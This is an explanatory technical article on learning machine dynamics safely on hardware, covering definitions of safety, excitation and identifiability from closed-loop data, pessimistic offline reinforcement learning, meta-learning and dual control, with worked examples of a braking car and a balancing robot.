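# Exploring for informative data versus staying with a known-safe policy when learning dynamics models on physical hardware

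## What does it mean to learn a machine's dynamics safely?

A dynamics model predicts a machine's next state from its present state and the action it takes. Engineers build such models for cars, drones, robot arms and walking robots, usually from a mixture of physics and recorded measurements, and a controller then uses the model to choose actions. Fitting a model to measurements is called system identification, and the results depend heavily on how the machine moved during measurement. A model fitted only to slow movements may be badly wrong about faster ones.

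Excitation is variation in states and inputs that is rich enough to determine the unknown parts of a model. It is risky on a physical machine because the controller has to vary the inputs before the model is accurate enough to predict their effects. Most projects therefore begin with a known-safe policy, a way of choosing actions that engineers already trust to keep the machine within its limits, though it usually makes the machine slower or less efficient. The difficulty is deciding when and how far to depart from this policy to collect better data.

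### A car braking on an unknown surface

Suppose a small remote-controlled car brakes in a straight line on a floor whose grip nobody has measured. Its state is its speed, though a fuller description would add position, heading and wheel rotation. Its action is the deceleration it requests from the brakes. A policy is a rule that chooses the action from the state or from the history of observations. For example, "request 2 m/s² whenever there is an obstacle ahead" is a known-safe policy on most floors.

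Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the dynamics in a form that much of this field shares:

next state = f(state, action) + noise

The function f is fixed but unknown. The noise is random and differs at every step, as small bumps in the floor would make it. For the car a very simple f will do. The friction coefficient μ sets the greatest deceleration the tyres can deliver, which is about 9.8μ m/s². Below that limit the car gets the braking it requests; above it the wheels slip. With time steps of a tenth of a second,

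next speed = speed − 0.1 × min(requested braking, 9.8μ) + noise

and μ is the only unknown. Real tyres are less tidy, with a grip that rises to a peak as the wheel begins to slip, and Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, describe them with a four-parameter curve. They also note that the peak friction of a wet road can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. That range can serve as the car's starting set of plausible models, meaning all the dynamics models still consistent with prior knowledge and the data so far. It is a wide range in practice: from 3 m/s, the shortest possible stop takes about half a metre at one end and a metre and a half at the other.

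Suppose the true value of μ is 0.5 and the noise in speed has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. One step of braking hard enough to make the wheels slip shows a deceleration of roughly 4.9 m/s², give or take 0.5, which gives μ to within about ±0.05. Averaging n such steps divides the error by the square root of n. After 25 steps, spread over a few stops, the error is about 0.01, and the interval within two standard errors of 0.5 is 0.48 to 0.52. The extra data has reduced the epistemic uncertainty, which is the part that more data can remove, but the noise in speed stays the same however many stops the machine makes.

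Most machines have more than one unknown number. Wendl and colleagues handle the general case by putting a margin of error around the model's best prediction for each combination of state and action. A function is plausible if it stays within the margin everywhere, and each round of data permanently rules out any function that falls outside the new margin anywhere. The margin narrows only around the states and actions the machine has tried.

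### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for quite different guarantees. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations in reinforcement learning alone, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. Most results on learning dynamics use one of three meanings.

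Under robust safety, the strictest standard, the machine never violates a constraint under any plausible model. If the constraint is that the car's wheels must never slip, and the friction coefficient μ may be as low as 0.3, then the car may request an acceleration of at most 2.9 m/s². The states or policies that pass such a test make up the safe set. The guarantee depends on how well the set of plausible models was chosen, and it requires noise with a known bound. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* that zero probability of failure cannot be achieved when a statistical model allows disturbances of any size.

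Probabilistic safety requires the probability of a violation to be at most some small δ. It matters whether δ applies to each step or to the whole run. A car that stays within its limits with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation. Lew and colleagues therefore bound the probability over the entire run. Their method plans motions that are safe under every model in a set that contains the true dynamics with high probability, so the motions are safe with at least that probability.

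Expected-cost safety assigns a cost to each violation and requires the average total per run to stay within a budget d. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place it in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a controller only encourages the machine to respect its constraints. Theorems of this kind often hold "with high probability". In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, that probability refers to randomness in the learning process. With high probability, every policy the method selects has an average cost within the budget, but a single run of such a policy may still exceed it.

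A policy can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under others, as an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows. Applied to the car, the example sets a cost of 1 for every time step spent beyond a marked line and a budget of 25. The car never crosses the line in 90 runs out of 100, but spends 100 steps beyond it in each of the other 10. The average cost is 10, so the policy has expected-cost safety. It fails a probabilistic requirement with δ = 5%, because 10% of runs end in a violation, and it also fails the robust requirement. Tetteh and Fleming found the same gap in trained policies when they tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. On one task, constrained policy optimization averaged a cost of 19 over all runs but 139 over the worst 10%.

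The probabilistic and expected-cost meanings coincide when a crash costs 1 and can happen only once per run, because the expected cost is then the probability of a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this fact in a proof. More generally, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a controller that keeps the expected number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost function on this principle, but notes in its appendix that the two constraints are still not equivalent. For example, a car with a 1% chance of spending 100 steps over the line violates the constraint in only one run in a hundred, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so a limit on that number strict enough to guarantee a low probability of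 violation would reject it.

### How hardware differs from simulation

In a simulator, a crash does no damage and the program can restore the starting state at once. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with real systems, many of which have no good simulator, are slow or expensive to run, and have to be explored directly, within their safety constraints.

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot, made from about $2,200 of parts, that learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour. Each trial on the hardware lasted 80 minutes. In simulation, the team trained 2,304 policies for the equivalent of about 13 hours each, or more than three years of walking in total, which is more data than anyone collects on one physical robot.

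The robot's body also changed while it learned. It wore holes in its feet, and its steps ground fine dust out of the wooden floor, which changed the friction. A leg broke during one trial, and the robot occasionally got tangled in its cables, so a person had to pause the run and free it. In a stress test, a knee motor on a cheaper version of the robot shut down from heat after about half an hour. The team cut the opening phase of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions can damage the machine. Wear also matters for the model. If f drifts, early measurements describe a slightly different machine, and a set of plausible models that only ever shrinks can end up excluding the true one.

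Failures that break nothing still take time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged every attempt by a small robot arm to move a cube into a tray and back out, with each task resetting the other. Over 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 27% of execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, a difference too small to be statistically significant in so short a test. When the cube ended up out of reach, the arm could not continue until a person put it back.

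A good simulator reduces the need for data from the machine but does not remove it. When Lupu and colleagues moved ten of their simulated policies to the physical robot, all ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. In earlier experiments, some policies scored well in the simulator by jittering the feet very fast. This depended on errors in the simulated contact with the ground and did not work on the robot.

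### Regret and meta-learning

Caution also reduces performance, and regret measures the loss relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics from the start. Wendl and colleagues add up this loss over all episodes, using the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint as the comparison. On the floor with μ = 0.5, a controller that knew the friction could stop the car from 3 m/s in about 0.9 metres without slipping, while the cautious policy of 2 m/s² needs 2.25 metres. Each cautious stop therefore adds about 1.3 metres of regret, and if the policy never changes, the total grows in proportion to the number of stops. A controller that identifies μ early accumulates regret over a few poor stops and very little afterwards. Some papers use simple regret, which judges only the final policy, so performance during learning can be arbitrarily bad. Dual control, the study of actions that serve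 both the task and the model, is largely about balancing early losses against better performance later. Wendl and colleagues treat safety differently from performance, tolerating poor performance during learning but requiring the safety constraint to hold in every episode.

Meta-learning is meant to shorten the learning on each new machine or surface by doing much of it beforehand. The designer trains across a family of related systems, such as the same car on different floors or the same robot arm with different loads, and each system is called a task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that trains in many kitchens so that it can find its way around a new one quickly. The survey separates an inner loop, in which the controller adapts to the current task, from an outer loop, which improves the inner loop over many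 tasks. The outer loop produces a meta-policy, and adaptation is the change in that policy's behaviour as data arrive from the system it is running on. The training objective affects how the policy gathers those data. Beck and colleagues observe that if the first few episodes on a new task do not count towards the score, the trained policy can take more risks in them. This is sensible in a simulator, but on hardware an unscored episode can still break a robot's leg.

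### The conflict

In the car example, the friction coefficient μ is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and slipping counts as the violation because a car with slipping wheels steers badly. Braking requests up to 2.9 m/s² are safe under every plausible model, but the models all predict the same next speed for these requests, so even a thousand gentle stops would not narrow the range of μ. A request of 4 m/s² would separate the models, because those with μ below 0.41 predict a slip and the others do not. This request is informative because the models disagree about slipping, but for the same reason it can't yet be proven safe.

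The toy model exaggerates somewhat. Real tyres slip very slightly even under gentle braking, and the relation between force and slip varies with the surface, so ordinary driving carries a faint signal about friction. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) reviews attempts to use this signal and reports that it is noisy and does not always follow the friction coefficient. Ojala's own method keeps only the moments of high slip, when the tyres can be expected to reach the limit of their grip. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates the coefficient as the largest traction seen without slipping. This is reasonable for a racing car, but it gives only a lower bound for a gently driven car.

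Sullivan and colleagues met the same problem in a simulation of a full-sized car. With ordinary driver inputs, their estimator tracked the friction in use at each moment quite well. Its estimate of the maximum available friction, which an emergency braking system needs in advance, stayed highly uncertain. An overestimate leads to a collision because the controller's calculations assume more braking than the tyres can deliver, while an underestimate erodes the driver's trust in the system. Regular emergency stops would reduce this uncertainty, but they are not acceptable in normal driving. The team's method instead adds torque at the wheels while still following the driver's request.

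How much safety conflicts with collecting informative data depends on the constraint and on how safety is defined. On an empty floor with soft barriers, a slip does no harm, so a hard stop is both safe and informative. An expected-cost budget may allow a few slips that robust safety would rule out.

Staying with the known-safe policy does not always solve the problem either. Lew and colleagues consider a free-flying space robot that picks up a payload of unknown mass. At first, the uncertainty may be so large that no plan reaches the goal with the required probability of safety. The robot can hold its position under a controller known to work, but it cannot do its job until it has moved the payload enough to learn how robot and payload behave together.

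## What can data from a known-safe policy teach, and what does it leave out?

A machine running its known-safe policy produces data every day at no added risk. The data show how the machine behaves under that policy, including how fast it recovers from a bump. But they may not show how it would behave under a different policy, and in some cases no amount of additional data from the same policy will.

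### Two robots with identical data

Consider a small balancing robot whose tilt from upright is x. At each time step the controller sends a motor command u, and the tilt changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise

The number a describes what the tilt does by itself, and b describes how strongly the command acts on it. Both are unknown. The known-safe policy pushes back in proportion to the tilt, u(t) = −k·x(t), with a fixed gain k. Putting this policy into the equation gives

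x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + noise

The data depend on a and b only through the combination a − bk. Any two pairs (a, b) with the same value of a − bk assign the same probabilities to the data, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however long the record is.

Suppose k = 0.7 and the tilt in the data halves at every step, apart from noise. A robot with a = 1.2 and b = 1 fits the data, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. So does a robot with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, because 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. Every other pair on the line a = 0.5 + 0.7b fits equally well. With the motor off, the robot with a = 1.2 tilts 20% further at each step until it falls over, while the one with a = 0.85 settles back to upright.

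Switching the motor off would separate the two, but it might break the robot. This is called an open-loop test, and data recorded with the controller running is called closed-loop data. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) points out that an open-loop test requires the machine to be stable by itself, whereas a closed-loop test only requires it to be stable together with its controller.

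Changing the gain while the controller runs gives the missing information. At k = 0.3, the robot with a = 1.2 multiplies its tilt by 0.9 per step, and the robot with a = 0.85 multiplies it by 0.7. If the measured multiplier is 0.9, then a − 0.7b = 0.5 and a − 0.3b = 0.9, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. But the new gain has to be safe under every plausible model, and the models on the line predict a multiplier of 0.5 + (0.7 − k)·b. If b is positive and at most 1, a gain of 0.3 keeps the multiplier at or below 0.9. If b could be as large as 2, the multiplier could reach 1.3 and the robot could fall.

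The alternative is to keep the gain at 0.7 and add a small known signal d to the command, so that

x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)·x(t) + b·d(t) + noise

The response to d gives b, and then a = 0.5 + 0.7b. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and d switches at random between +0.05 and −0.05. After N steps the standard error of b is 0.1/(0.05√N), or about 0.06 after 1,000 steps, which is small enough to easily distinguish b = 1 from b = 0.5. The known-safe policy keeps running throughout and halves the effect of each push at every step, so if b is at most 1, the extra tilt never exceeds 0.05 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.1 degrees. This bound relies on the earlier data, which established the halving.

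Pelckmans (2010) gives the same two remedies in lecture notes on system identification: adding an external input signal or switching the regulator between settings during the experiment.

### Persistent and finite excitation

When a model has many unknown parameters, engineers need a general test of whether the data vary enough. For the balancing robot, let φ be the pair (x, u), the two measured quantities that multiply a and b. Each time step contributes a matrix φφᵀ, and the sum of these matrices measures how much information the data give about every combination of parameters. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum is the amount of information about the combination that the data determine worst.

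Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, state two conditions of this kind. Finite excitation requires that, over the stored measurements,

smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ ≥ λ, for some λ > 0

Persistent excitation is stricter because it requires a similar lower bound over every time window of some fixed length T while the machine runs. Finite excitation is enough when the parameters are constant, but a robot whose feet wear down needs something closer to persistent excitation because its old measurements gradually stop applying. Naveed and colleagues work in continuous time and build φ from integrals over short intervals, which avoids differentiating noisy measurements.

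Under u = −0.7x, the sum for the balancing robot is Σx² times the matrix with rows (1, −0.7) and (−0.7, 0.49). Its eigenvalues are 1.49·Σx² and exactly zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the line of indistinguishable models, along which a rises by 0.7 for every unit increase in b. Longer records increase the larger eigenvalue, but the other remains zero. With the added signal d and b = 1, the smallest eigenvalue grows by about 0.0016 per step and reaches 1.6 after 1,000 steps. The error in the worst-determined combination of a and b is then roughly the noise divided by the square root of this eigenvalue, or 0.08.

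A signal also has to be complex enough to determine the model's parameters. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which a signal is persistently exciting of order n if the covariance matrix of n successive values has no zero eigenvalue. A sine wave has order two, so it can determine only two parameters of a simple input–output model, while a signal that switches at random has every order.

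### When ordinary operation is informative enough

Many machines get enough excitation without a planned experiment. Most known-safe policies follow a changing target r, for example u = k·(r − x), and the term k·r then excites the system as d does. A delivery robot that speeds up, slows down and turns all day generates such a signal, but only within the range of its usual commands. Feedback that varies over time also helps. If the controller uses one gain at low speed and another at high speed, and the dynamics are the same at both, the data give the two equations needed to find a and b.

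Noise alone can be enough if the controller has memory. Suppose the balancing robot's policy also reacts to the previous tilt, u(t) = −0.5x(t) − 0.2x(t−1). Then

x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·x(t) − 0.2b·x(t−1) + noise

and the coefficient on the older tilt gives b. Random bumps keep the tilt moving, and because the command no longer depends on the present tilt alone, the effects of a and b separate. Hu and colleagues prove a general version for a standard class of linear models: if the controller's order or delay is high enough relative to the machine's, the closed-loop data identify the model without any probing signal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the policy with memory above works without meeting it. A fixed gain on a first-order machine, as in the original example, fails both the condition and the task. For such cases Hu and colleagues prove that a bounded probing signal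 of high enough order always suffices.

Their method chooses the probing signal step by step to reduce the estimation error while keeping the disturbance to the output within user-set limits. It computes the expected disturbance from its current estimate of the machine, so the actual disturbance may exceed those limits early in an experiment, when the estimate may still be poor.

In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) noted some confusion about whether identification from closed-loop data could succeed, and attributed it to certain common methods failing on such data. Closed-loop data are often usable, but this depends on the controller and the signals entering the loop as well as on the machine.

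### How feedback can bias the estimate

Data can vary a lot and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a car is on cruise control in hilly country, and each measurement is taken after the speed has settled. The speed is y = b·u + v, where u is the throttle and v is the unmeasured effect of the hills. The controller sets u = k·(r − y), where r is the target speed and k is a positive constant. If r never changes, then y = r − u/k at every measurement, so a plot of speed against throttle is a straight line with slope −1/k, and more throttle appears to slow the car down. The plot shows the controller's rule, because the throttle is high exactly when the car is climbing.

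If the target speed varies independently of the hills, ordinary regression gives an average of the true b and the false −1/k, weighted by the variances of r and v. For b = 1 and equal variances, the estimate is 0.25, and more data does not correct it. If the variance of the target speed is nine times that of the slope effect, the estimate rises to 0.85. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) states that in dynamic systems, too, the bias tends to be small when noise fed back through the controller makes up little of the input. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that a neural model fitted directly to the recorded inputs and outputs may also never recover the true system, because the noise affects both.

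One way to correct the bias is to compare how speed and throttle each respond to changes in r. The ratio of the two responses is exactly b, because r is unrelated to the hills. Statisticians call r an instrumental variable. Ljung and Forssell (1999) show in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* that a suitable model of the noise also removes the bias. The balancing robot needs no correction as long as its sensor is accurate and each bump is independent of the earlier ones, because the controller then chooses each command with no information about the bump that follows. A steady wind would violate the independence assumption.

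### Coverage

In the linear examples, measurements at small tilts also determine the behaviour at large tilts. But real machines are nonlinear, and a flexible model such as a neural network is reliable only near the states and actions in its data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard bound for a tabular model, in which the bound on the error for a given state and action is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. There is no bound for a state and action with no visits, such as a hard stop in the gently braked car of the previous section.

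A common way to detect poor coverage is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The networks agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested this in *Offline Robotic World Model* with five networks trained on the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. As the model predicted further into the future from its own predictions, its error and the networks' disagreement grew together. Disagreement is an imperfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on the same narrow data can make the same mistake.

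### The pessimistic remedy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further trials on the machine. Its main danger is that the policy finds actions that look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the usual attitude to uncertainty has to change here. A learner that can collect more data does well to overrate uncertain actions, because trying them corrects the error. With a fixed dataset nothing corrects it, so pessimistic methods underrate uncertain actions instead. In its simplest form the policy maximises

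reward − λ × model uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes two methods from 2020 that established the approach for learned dynamics models. MOPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, and MOReL builds a pessimistic model that discourages the policy from leaving known regions. Applied to the car, a strong penalty keeps braking requests near the 2.9 m/s² at which all plausible models agree.

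*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard result that a pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty expected along the best policy's path. The loss is therefore small when the safe data cover what the best policy would do, but the bound guarantees almost nothing if, for example, the best policy brakes hard and the data contain only gentle stops. The paper's method also stops each simulated run as soon as it leaves the region where the model is reliable.

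Li and colleagues applied MOPO to a physical robot, an ANYmal D. It walked under an already trained policy for about an hour and recorded 180,000 transitions. A program drew random velocity commands and predicted where each would take the robot. If the predicted position lay outside a rectangular boundary, the program drew another command, and after several failures it sent the robot back towards the centre. The random commands added variety to the data while the trained policy kept the robot upright.

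The team also varied the penalty when training on data from an expert walking policy. With λ at 0.5 or below, the new policy scored well inside the learned model but collided or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics. At 2.0 or above, it often stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1.0 worked, but Li and colleagues say the right setting may differ between tasks. They report successfully deploying a policy trained on the robot's own data, but add in the appendix that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning. The hour of walking data contained no falls or collisions and no labels for when the feet touched the ground. Adding simulated data with contact labels made the policies more stable.

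Ni and colleagues question pessimism, the practice of penalizing actions on which the models disagree. Their simplest example has two actions, but the dataset contains only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. The models disagree roughly ten times as much on the unseen action, so a strong enough penalty makes the policy always choose the familiar one, even if the other is much better. Their alternative trains a policy with memory on many plausible models at once, without a penalty. When it runs, the policy briefly tries the unseen action and keeps whichever gives more reward, so it loses a little if the unseen action is worse but gains a lot if it is better.

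On 33 simulated datasets, the method's results depended on coverage. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. A careful policy that repeats the same movements produces narrow coverage, so the data most common on hardware are the least favourable to the method. Its advantage also comes from trying unfamiliar actions during deployment, which is harmless in the two-action example but may be harmful on a robot. The effect of pessimism varied across these tests. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, Ni and colleagues nearly doubled the score, from 54 to 106, by putting a penalty back.

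*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids choosing a penalty in advance. In its simulated experiments, pessimistic policies did better when the machine continued with the same task, and optimistic ones did better when the dynamics and the reward changed. The method therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances and chooses among them at each state once new data arrive. This improves performance but does not guarantee safety while the machine tries the more optimistic policies. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, instead keeps a cautious policy as a fallback during exploration.

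### Twenty motors and a cautious controller

Cautiously collected data can teach a lot when engineers have other knowledge to add, as a study of electric motors shows. In *Meta-learning of data-driven controllers with automatic model reference tuning*, Busetto, Breschi and colleagues (2024) wanted to tune speed controllers for brushless motors with different loads. They combined two motors with ten loads, giving 20 configurations whose load inertia varied sixteenfold. The underlying theory assumed open-loop data, but open-loop tests risked a runaway, in which the motor speeds up out of control. The team therefore collected all the data under a conservative PI controller, which computes its command from the present error and the sum of past errors. They changed the target speed in steps to excite the motors, recorded each configuration for 20 seconds at 1,000 samples per second, and used an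 instrumental variable to deal with noise.

Ten randomly chosen configurations served as prior experience. For each one, the team tuned a controller by running 30 closed-loop trials of 5 seconds. For a new motor, the meta-learning method mixed these ten controllers, giving more weight to those that had performed well and to those from motors that had responded similarly. The team tested the result on the other ten configurations.

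| Method | Average error from the desired response (rpm) | Data time per new motor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning by repeated trials | 88.3 ± 32.0 | 150 s |
| Mixture of earlier controllers | 90.5 ± 29.7 | 40 s |
| Classical tuning from recorded data | 193.4 ± 116.2 | 40 s |

The mixture nearly matched separate tuning with about a quarter of the data. The classical method, which had the same 40 seconds per motor but no experience of other motors, made more than twice the error. Cautious data were thus enough to choose among controllers that already worked on similar machines, but were much less useful on their own. Gathering the prior experience took 1,700 seconds of experiments on the first ten configurations. The method saves 110 seconds per new motor, so it starts to save time overall after about fifteen new motors.

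### Is an accurate model necessary?

Busetto and colleagues designed a controller directly from data, without estimating a dynamics model. This suggests an objection to much of the above, which is that designing a controller may not require separate values for a and b. The literature on identification for control has developed this argument since about 1990. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) gives an example in which the true machine, left alone, returns to its starting point after a push, while its model stays wherever the push left it. The model is badly wrong about the machine's behavior without control, but under strong feedback with gain K, the machine responds at a rate of K + 1 and the model at a rate of K, a difference of 1% when K = 100.

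Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2022) note in *Control-oriented meta-learning* that an adaptive controller, which adjusts its parameters as it runs, can follow its target accurately even if those parameters never converge to their true values. They train for tracking performance instead of model accuracy.

If engineers use a model of the balancing robot on the line a = 0.5 + 0.7b to predict what happens at a new gain k, the error in the predicted multiplier is (k − 0.7) times the error in b. This error hardly matters for a small change in gain. At k = 0.8, for example, the models with b = 1 and b = 0.5 predict multipliers of 0.4 and 0.45. But the model with a = 0.675 and b = 0.25 also fits the original data, and it predicts that a much larger gain of 2.7 would remove any tilt in one step. If the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, that gain multiplies the tilt by −1.5 at every step, and the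 robot falls over.

Gevers similarly concludes that data should come from conditions close to those in which the new controller will work. In one simulated test, the task was to estimate the largest feedback gain that would keep a system stable, which was actually 2.2. Gevers compared 1,000 open-loop measurements with 1,000 taken under a moderate gain and a randomly varying target, choosing the signals so that the output varied equally in both. On average, the open-loop data justified gains up to 1.36, and the closed-loop data justified gains up to 2.04. Feedback made the data more useful for this purpose, but the experiment also included a strong external signal, which a machine in routine operation may not have.

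The new controller depends on the model, so nobody can collect data under it in advance. Engineers therefore work in rounds. They identify the machine under the current controller, improve the controller, and repeat. Gevers reports that industry adopted this quickly, since process plants were producing large amounts of closed-loop data and operators disliked switching controllers off. Most of the improvement usually came after the first round. The rounds may not converge to the best controller, or even to a stable one, so each change requires caution. The best experiment also depends on the unknown machine, so approximating that experiment requires a preliminary model.

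More recent work on designing controllers directly from data has the same limits. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) argues that whether this approach is sensible depends on the data, how much engineers already know about the machine, and how willing they are to accept failure.

A model that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. Records of gentle braking are enough to make gentle braking smoother, but not to predict how soon the car can stop in an emergency.

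## How much exploration pays when only performance is at stake?

Data from a known-safe policy can lack the information most needed to improve the controller, such as how strongly the balancing robot's motor acts. Suppose for now that nothing can break, so a bad command only reduces performance. Exploration then makes the machine perform worse for a while, and the better model makes up for the loss later. Choosing how much to explore is a well-defined mathematical problem, and for linear systems it has a simple approximate answer.

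### Acting and investigating at once

Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, posed the problem in 1960 and named it dual control. A controller for an unknown machine must steer the machine while learning how it behaves, and each command affects both. As *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also accounts for the observations a command will produce. Machine-learning researchers call the same idea Bayesian reinforcement learning.

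Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a very small case with one unknown number θ. Each command u produces a reading y = θu + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The controller's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, and a reading shrinks the variance to

new P = P / (1 + P·u²)

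A large command makes θ easier to estimate from noisy measurements, and a command of zero gives no information about it. Suppose the ideal command is θ itself and the loss from a command u is (u − θ)². If the current estimate of θ has mean m and variance P, the expected loss is (u − m)² + P, which is lowest at u = m. Choosing u = m treats the best estimate as correct, which is called certainty equivalence.

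Now suppose two commands remain, with m = 0 and P = 4. Certainty equivalence chooses u = 0, pays an expected cost of 4, learns nothing and pays 4 again, for a total of 8. With a different first command, the expected total is

u² + 4 + 4/(1 + 4u²)

The total is lowest at u ≈ 0.87, where it is 0.75 + 4 + 1 = 5.75. The deliberate error of 0.87 adds 0.75 immediately and reduces the second command's contribution by 3.

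Exploration does not always lower the total. If P = 1 and two commands remain, the total is u² + 1 + 1/(1 + u²), which is smallest at u = 0, where the controller does not explore. If three commands remain, exploring helps again, because two later commands benefit from what the first one reveals. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how uncertain the controller is and on how long it can use what it learns.

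### Why the exact solution is rarely computable

Dynamic programming extends this calculation to any number of steps. It starts at the last step and finds the lowest-cost command for every possible belief. It then works backward, choosing at each step the command that minimizes immediate cost plus average later cost. For a machine that moves, the calculation covers every combination of physical state and belief. It treats learning as a predictable change in the belief, so it values information correctly without a separate exploration bonus.

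The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. In the small example with m different from zero, the best first command of two is the root of a fifth-degree polynomial. With three commands, the controller has to average the resulting costs over every possible reading. Wang and colleagues note that even this one-parameter problem generally has no closed formula for the later costs.

The balancing robot needs six numbers: its tilt, the means and variances of a and b, and the covariance between them. A grid with 100 values for each has a trillion points. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) compares dynamic programming with an approximate method. The two gave similar costs in one and two dimensions, but in three dimensions the coarse grid raised the cost of dynamic programming to 43.0, against 35.3 for the approximate method. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional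 information state* (2023) adds that when the controller plans for the worst case, no finite list of numbers is generally enough to summarise the past data.

A few special cases have exact solutions. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves one in which the commands have a known strength but an unknown sign, as when motors may be wired backwards. The dynamics also scale the state by a known factor and turn it in an unknown direction. The optimal controller measures how strongly the data favour the best-fitting model. If the evidence exceeds a threshold that grows with the square of the distance from the target, the controller acts on that model. Otherwise it adds a random component to the command. The solution requires exact measurements of the state and does not penalize large commands.

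Most researchers look for good approximations. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, for example, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) replace the normally distributed noise with simpler noise with the same mean and variance, and prove that standard iterative methods converge for the simplified problem.

### A rule for linear systems

The best-understood case is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The next state is a linear function of the present state and command, plus noise, and the cost of each step is a weighted sum of the squares of that state and command. The balancing robot is an example if its cost is, say, tilt² + command². A standard formula gives the best feedback gain when a and b are known. Otherwise, the controller can estimate them, compute the gain as if the estimates were correct, and add random noise of variance s to each command. The remaining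 question is how large s should be.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) answer this question in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* by balancing two losses over a run of T steps. The added noise disturbs the machine at every step, causing a loss proportional to s each time and about Ts over the whole run.

The other loss comes from errors in the model. As in the balancing robot's experiment with a small added signal, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(sT). The cost of a wrong gain grows with the square of the error, because the cost curve is flat at the best gain, just as a bowl is flat at the bottom. The loss per step is therefore about 1/(sT), and over T steps it adds up to 1/s. Leaving out constant factors,

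regret ≈ 1/s + Ts

The controller does not start with its final estimate, but updating the gain at intervals that double in length changes only the constants.

For T = 10,000, with all constants set to one, the formula gives:

| Noise variance s | Loss from model error (1/s) | Loss from added noise (Ts) | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

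Regret is lowest when the variance s is 1/√T, where the two losses are equal and the regret is 2√T. Doubling or halving s from this value raises the regret by only 25%, but changing it by a factor of ten in either direction makes the regret about five times as large.

A longer run justifies less noise per step but more exploration in total. For a million steps, the best noise variance falls to 0.001 and the regret rises to 2,000. The run is a hundred times as long but the regret is only ten times as large, so the average loss per step falls from 0.02 to 0.002. If the run length is unknown, the controller can shrink the variance as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, and the regret still grows at the same rate.

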